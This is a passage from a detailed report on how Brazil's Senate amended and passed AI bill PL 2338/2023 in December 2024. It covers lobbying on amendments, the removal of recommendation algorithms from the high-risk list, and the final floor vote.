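The chapter had support well beyond the left. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, read out the names on a letter from artists, including Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and the actor Fernanda Torres. Costa compared creative work to the iron that a steelmaker has to buy. Viana praised the protection of artists from the chair, and even Rogério said friends had approached him about it. Newspapers and broadcasters also sided with the artists. The chapter's most prominent critic in the committee conceded that creators should be paid, which left the technology associations with few senators willing to argue otherwise.

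### How much of the influence is documented?

The letters, hearings and amendments are public. On 5 December, Gomes publicly thanked Febraban, the health-sector confederation CNSaúde, Fiesp, CNI, the cultural and broadcasting sectors and Coalizão Direitos na Rede for supporting his work. He did not mention ABES, Brasscom or Conselho Digital. The list shows who had access to him and whose support he wanted to advertise, but not who changed which clause, particularly since it includes organisations that had fought each other over the labour rules.

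People working in the Senate or following the committee told Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that technology companies wrote amendments for senators. In its article, Núcleo did not name these sources or identify any specific amendment that a company had written.

The amendments offer some circumstantial support. On 2 December de Jesus, Lucas and Efraim Filho each proposed that a new purpose alone should not change a company's role under the law. De Jesus and Carlos Portinho both tried to delete the same two provisions on ANPD's powers, for the same reason according to Senado Federal's copy of the 3 December report. Also on that day, ABES suggested stating that only a specific law could put content recommendation on the high-risk list, and Marcos Rogério (2024) filed an amendment reserving the regulation of online content for specific legislation. Like ABES, de Jesus cited Japan and Singapore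 in arguing for free training.

Such overlaps suggest that drafts or talking points were circulating, which is ordinary in any legislature, but they do not show who wrote the shared text. Senators may also have copied from each other. Gomes rejected all three amendments on a system's purpose, so a shared origin did not guarantee success.

Núcleo asked the Senate for the names of non-parliamentary visitors at the sessions of 3 to 5 December, when the committee held its last negotiations. The Senate's security department refused, citing an internal rule that treats visitors' names as personal information under the data protection law. Núcleo noted that the Chamber of Deputies answers similar requests.

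## How did recommendation algorithms leave the high-risk list, and how did the Senate vote?

Gomes removed recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list between 28 November and 3 December 2024, after three senators proposed it. The removal helped him win over the opposition. When the full Senate passed the bill on 10 December, only four senators registered dissent.

### What the deleted item covered

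Article 14 lists the high-risk uses. The deleted item covered the AI that internet services use to choose and distribute content. Gomes summed it up as the AI systems of "internet applications", Brazilian law's term for online services in general, from social networks to shopping sites.

If the algorithm that picks each viewer's next clip in a video app had stayed on the list, the company would have had to prepare an algorithmic impact assessment, covering risks such as steering children towards dangerous stunts, and publish its conclusions. Viewers could also have asked for an explanation, contested a result and requested human review, although these rights suit a rejected job applicant better than a video viewer. The high-risk duties did not include rules on which posts platforms had to remove.

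Without the high-risk label, viewers keep only the basic rights that apply to every AI system, and the company no longer has to study how its algorithm affects them.

### Which amendments removed it, and when

Senators had been filing amendments on the item since June. Laércio Oliveira proposed no. 101 on 20 June, and Carlos Portinho and Marcos Rogério followed on 3 July with nos. 113 and 121. Gomes accepted none of them, and the item was still in the text he read on 28 November.

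On 2 December, Rogério (no. 153), Mecias de Jesus (no. 165) and Izalci Lucas (no. 183) filed three more amendments. In the committee transcript published by Senado Federal, Gomes cites all three as the basis for the deletion. He rejected two others, no. 177 by de Jesus and no. 179 by Humberto Costa, which would have kept or reworded the item. De Jesus had therefore filed one amendment to delete the item and another to keep or reword it, perhaps as a fallback.

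Rogério attracted most of the attention. Rogerio Marinho, a PL leader, had sent him to the committee, where he took charge of the free-expression issues. Government senators singled out his amendments as the ones to fight on the floor. But Gomes accepted Rogério's amendment, no. 153, only in part, while he accepted those of de Jesus and Lucas, nos. 165 and 183, in full. The committee's list wrongly showed no. 165 as partly accepted and no. 183 as accepted both in full and in part. Gomes corrected these errors on 10 December.

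All three amendments appear as accepted in his report of 3 December, according to the lists in Senado Federal's record of the bill. The deletion therefore came before the committee postponed that day's meeting, and Data Privacy Brasil's appeal of the same date to keep the item was probably too late. The only amendment added to the list on 5 December was Rogério's no. 157, which became article 77.

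The related changes to articles 15 and 31 are harder to date. Gomes linked the first to no. 153 and made the second for the same reasons. But that amendment was listed as "partly accepted", so he could have adopted more of it on 4 or 5 December without changing its listing. Talks certainly continued, since Marinho says in the transcript of the 5 December floor session, Senado Federal's *174ª Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária* (2024), that he and Rogério were working on the text with Gomes until minutes before the committee voted. Viana later recalled suspending a meeting so that Gomes could remove disputed points about social networks. He gave no date, but was most likely referring to the postponement of 3 December.

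The table shows what happened to each provision. It combines Gomes's explanations of 5 and 10 December.

| Provision | Change | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk list (art. 14): AI systems of internet applications | Deleted | 153, 165, 183 |
| Criteria for adding high-risk uses (art. 15): risks to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process and political pluralism | Deleted | 153 |
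| Generative AI and information integrity (art. 31) | Deleted | In line with 153 |
| Information integrity in the reporting of serious incidents | Kept | 154, rejected |
| Information integrity as a founding principle (art. 2) and a defined term (art. 4) | Kept | 201, rejected on the floor |
| Protection of free expression (art. 77) | Added | 157 |

Gomes justified all these changes by the need to protect free expression. Oddly, the criteria he deleted from article 15 included risks to free expression. If an AI system silenced lawful speech on a large scale, regulators could no longer cite that criterion to add it to the high-risk list.

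### Could a regulator put them back on the list?

The list remained open, so deleting an item did not by itself prevent the SIA from adding it back later. The main obstacle to doing so is Article 77. Gomes described it only as a guard against readings of the law that restrict free expression, but the clause Rogério had proposed reserves the regulation of online content for specific legislation. If the SIA classified a video app's recommendations as high-risk, it would be regulating how online content circulates, and the company could argue that only Congress may do that.

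The regulator would have a weak case even without article 77. It could not rely on an algorithm's effect on an election or on the reliability of news, since those criteria are gone. It would have to find another kind of harm and meet article 16's stricter duty to give reasons. The company could also point out that the Senate had deleted this use from the high-risk list and then refused to restore it.

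Recommendation algorithms can probably return to the high-risk list only through a new law, though Gomes's response to two floor amendments on risks to minors is some evidence against this reading. When he rejected them, he said that articles 13 to 16 already dealt with the subject, and articles 15 and 16 contain the power to add uses to the list. His answer works well for a chatbot sold to children, but for an algorithm that recommends videos to them it conflicts with article 77, and Gomes did not explain which should prevail.

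### Was the deletion needed to protect free expression?

Gomes called the item "excessively generic" and argued that its technical imprecision could harm important sectors, including some connected with fundamental rights such as free expression. The first objection is somewhat persuasive if the item was as broad as his summary of it, since nearly every online service now uses AI somewhere.

Gomes could have rewritten the vague item, and Rogério Carvalho's amendment no. 189 offered narrower wording. It would have covered the large-scale distribution, prioritisation, amplification or alteration of content by services open to minors. Gomes rejected it because the bill already prohibited AI systems that facilitate child sexual abuse material, but that prohibition does not cover an algorithm that sends a thirteen-year-old one video after another about extreme dieting. Carvalho's wording had a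 weakness, however, as it also extended to services that merely "impact" children's rights.

Marcos Rogério objected to the bill's language on information integrity. He read out the wording about protecting the reliability, accuracy and consistency of information, and asked who would have the power to decide what was reliable or accurate. In his view, the government had recently created a kind of "ministry of truth", a body that judges what counts as disinformation, and the bill risked confirming it. He also mentioned the Supreme Court case under way that week on the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's main internet law, and insisted that only elected representatives could make such rules.

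His was a fair question about article 15, because a regulator would have needed some view of what reliable information is to add a use to the list for threatening information integrity. The objection is weaker against the item in article 14, which listed a type of system and did not require anyone to judge individual posts.

Costa thought the disagreement was artificial. He told the committee that the bill was about the companies that make AI, not about fake news or the people who spread it, and that someone who asks an AI system for an article and pays for it should at least get accurate information. This was an argument for keeping article 31, on generative AI. Rogério did not really answer it, because the law can require developers to make their products more accurate without having an official decide what is true. But the argument had little bearing on recommendation algorithms, which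 can do harm while distributing accurate material. Costa returned to those on 10 December, when he said that social networks should have been classed as high-risk.

Gomes answered critics on this side that information integrity had survived as a founding principle and a defined term. Randolfe Rodrigues praised the principle as a way to fight deepfakes, at the same meeting where Rogério said the wording had been removed. Just before the committee voted, Viana said that only people who manipulate fake news fail to defend information integrity. Both sides could claim success, but Rogério got more in practice, because a founding principle can help a court interpret the law but does not require a company to do anything specific. The remaining reference to information integrity with direct practical effect is in the rules on reporting serious incidents.

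### Why the floor vote moved to 10 December

Pacheco had hoped to hold the final vote on 5 December, right after the committee's vote. Several senators who had not sat on the committee objected. Plínio Valério said the 51 senators present were too few to decide something so important. Jorge Seif said he needed to read the changes first. Eduardo Girão, of the Novo party, asked for two weeks.

Randolfe suspected that some of them were stalling because they wanted no regulation of AI. Costa also preferred to vote immediately. Gomes accepted a delay. He said that 70% of the colleagues who had raised the text with him since the previous day had misunderstood it, and he took it as a good sign that both camps were "sufficiently" annoyed.

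Pacheco proposed approving urgency that day and voting on the bill the following Tuesday. The Senate agreed, and Girão recorded his opposition. Marinho promised opposition senators a technical note on what had changed.

Girão tried again on the Tuesday, asking for a special debate with eleven business associations, including CNI, ABES and Brasscom. Pacheco refused, citing the jurists' 12 hearings, the committee's 14 and a debate the full Senate had already held on 11 June.

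### Forty-five amendments and three requests for separate votes

Senators proposed 45 amendments on the floor, numbered 200 to 244. Esperidião Amin, of the Progressistas party, filed 30 of them and later withdrew 14. Gomes recommended rejecting the remaining 31.

Two of Costa's amendments would have reversed the committee's changes. No. 217 would have put internet applications back on the high-risk list, and no. 218 would have restored article 31 and the deleted criterion in article 15. Amin's no. 201, by contrast, would have removed every mention of information integrity. Gomes rejected all three, which kept the committee's compromise. Amin also proposed deleting the chapter on the rights of affected people (no. 230) and replacing the bill with a 16-article version that had its own rules on content recommendation (no. 235).

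Parties asked for separate votes on only three amendments:

- **No. 229**, by Carlos Portinho, would have changed or deleted copyright rules. The PL made the request.
- **No. 239**, by Amin, added criteria for classifying systems as high-risk and cut back the powers of the coordinating authority where no sector regulator exists. Progressistas made the request.
- **No. 243**, by Carvalho and others, dealt with AI systems that put minors at risk. The PT made the request.

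The PT did not ask for a separate vote on either of Costa's attempts to undo the deletion, even though Randolfe had said on 5 December that the government side wanted to reopen the matter. Instead, it asked for one on the narrower issue of children, which also had support from the right. Damares Alves, a conservative senator, had signed no. 243 and said its supporters came under heavy pressure that day.

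All three parties withdrew their requests. According to the Senado Federal transcript of 10 December, Gomes told the Senate that the withdrawals were part of the agreement to postpone the vote. He argued that nobody would lose, because the Chamber could improve the text and the Senate would then debate it again. The agreement also protected the parties from each other, because if the PL had insisted on a vote about copyright, the PT could have insisted on one about platforms, and either might have lost.

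The parties also had particular reasons. Alves accepted the rejection of no. 243 because a separate bill on protecting children online, PL 2628/2022, had already gone to the Chamber. Amin won a change to article 44, which now authorises the executive to establish the SIA instead of establishing it directly. He had compared the SIA to Orwell's Big Brother and argued that under the Constitution only the president of the Republic can initiate the creation of such a body. The Senate treated the change as a drafting adjustment, but if a government never used the authorisation, the law would lack the system meant to coordinate its enforcement.

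Amin also wanted a list of systems that should not count as high-risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. Gomes said he would use the suggestions, but the only change the chair announced before the vote was to article 44.

### The vote of 10 December

Girão was the bill's main opponent in the debate. He called the high-risk category vague, feared "disguised censorship", and thought the copyright rules and paperwork would drive investment abroad. Viana replied that the bill did not contain a single line on censoring what people post. Alessandro Vieira agreed that the talk of fear and censorship had nothing to do with the text. The deletion and article 77 left little basis for Girão's warning about online content, but they did not affect his economic objections.

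Senator Weverton, who was chairing, closed the discussion early and held a symbolic vote, letting the remaining speakers talk afterwards. He read out three votes against, from Cleitinho, Girão and Hamilton Mourão. Magno Malta of the PL asked to add his a little later. Malta saw merit in the bill but distrusted the SIA because, in his experience, Brazil's existing agencies failed to do their job. Cleitinho and Mourão did not speak in the debate. Nobody proposed amendments in the supplementary round, and the seven remaining bills joined to PL 2338/2023 were archived.

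Most of the opposition had accepted the bill, although many of its members distrusted it. Izalci Lucas said that removing several points from the text had made the agreement possible. He did not list them, but he had proposed one of the three amendments behind the deletion. Gomes thanked Rogério for leading the PL's negotiations. Costa also voted for the bill, despite losing on platforms and on workers' right to human review. He considered it the best text available and particularly wanted to save the copyright rules.

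The bill also needs the Chamber's approval to become law. Gomes expected it back in the Senate in the first half of 2025, but the Senate only sent it to the Chamber on 17 March, more than three months after the vote. The Chamber then heard again from industry, the Ministry of Culture and rights holders, who reopened the arguments over impact assessments and copyright.
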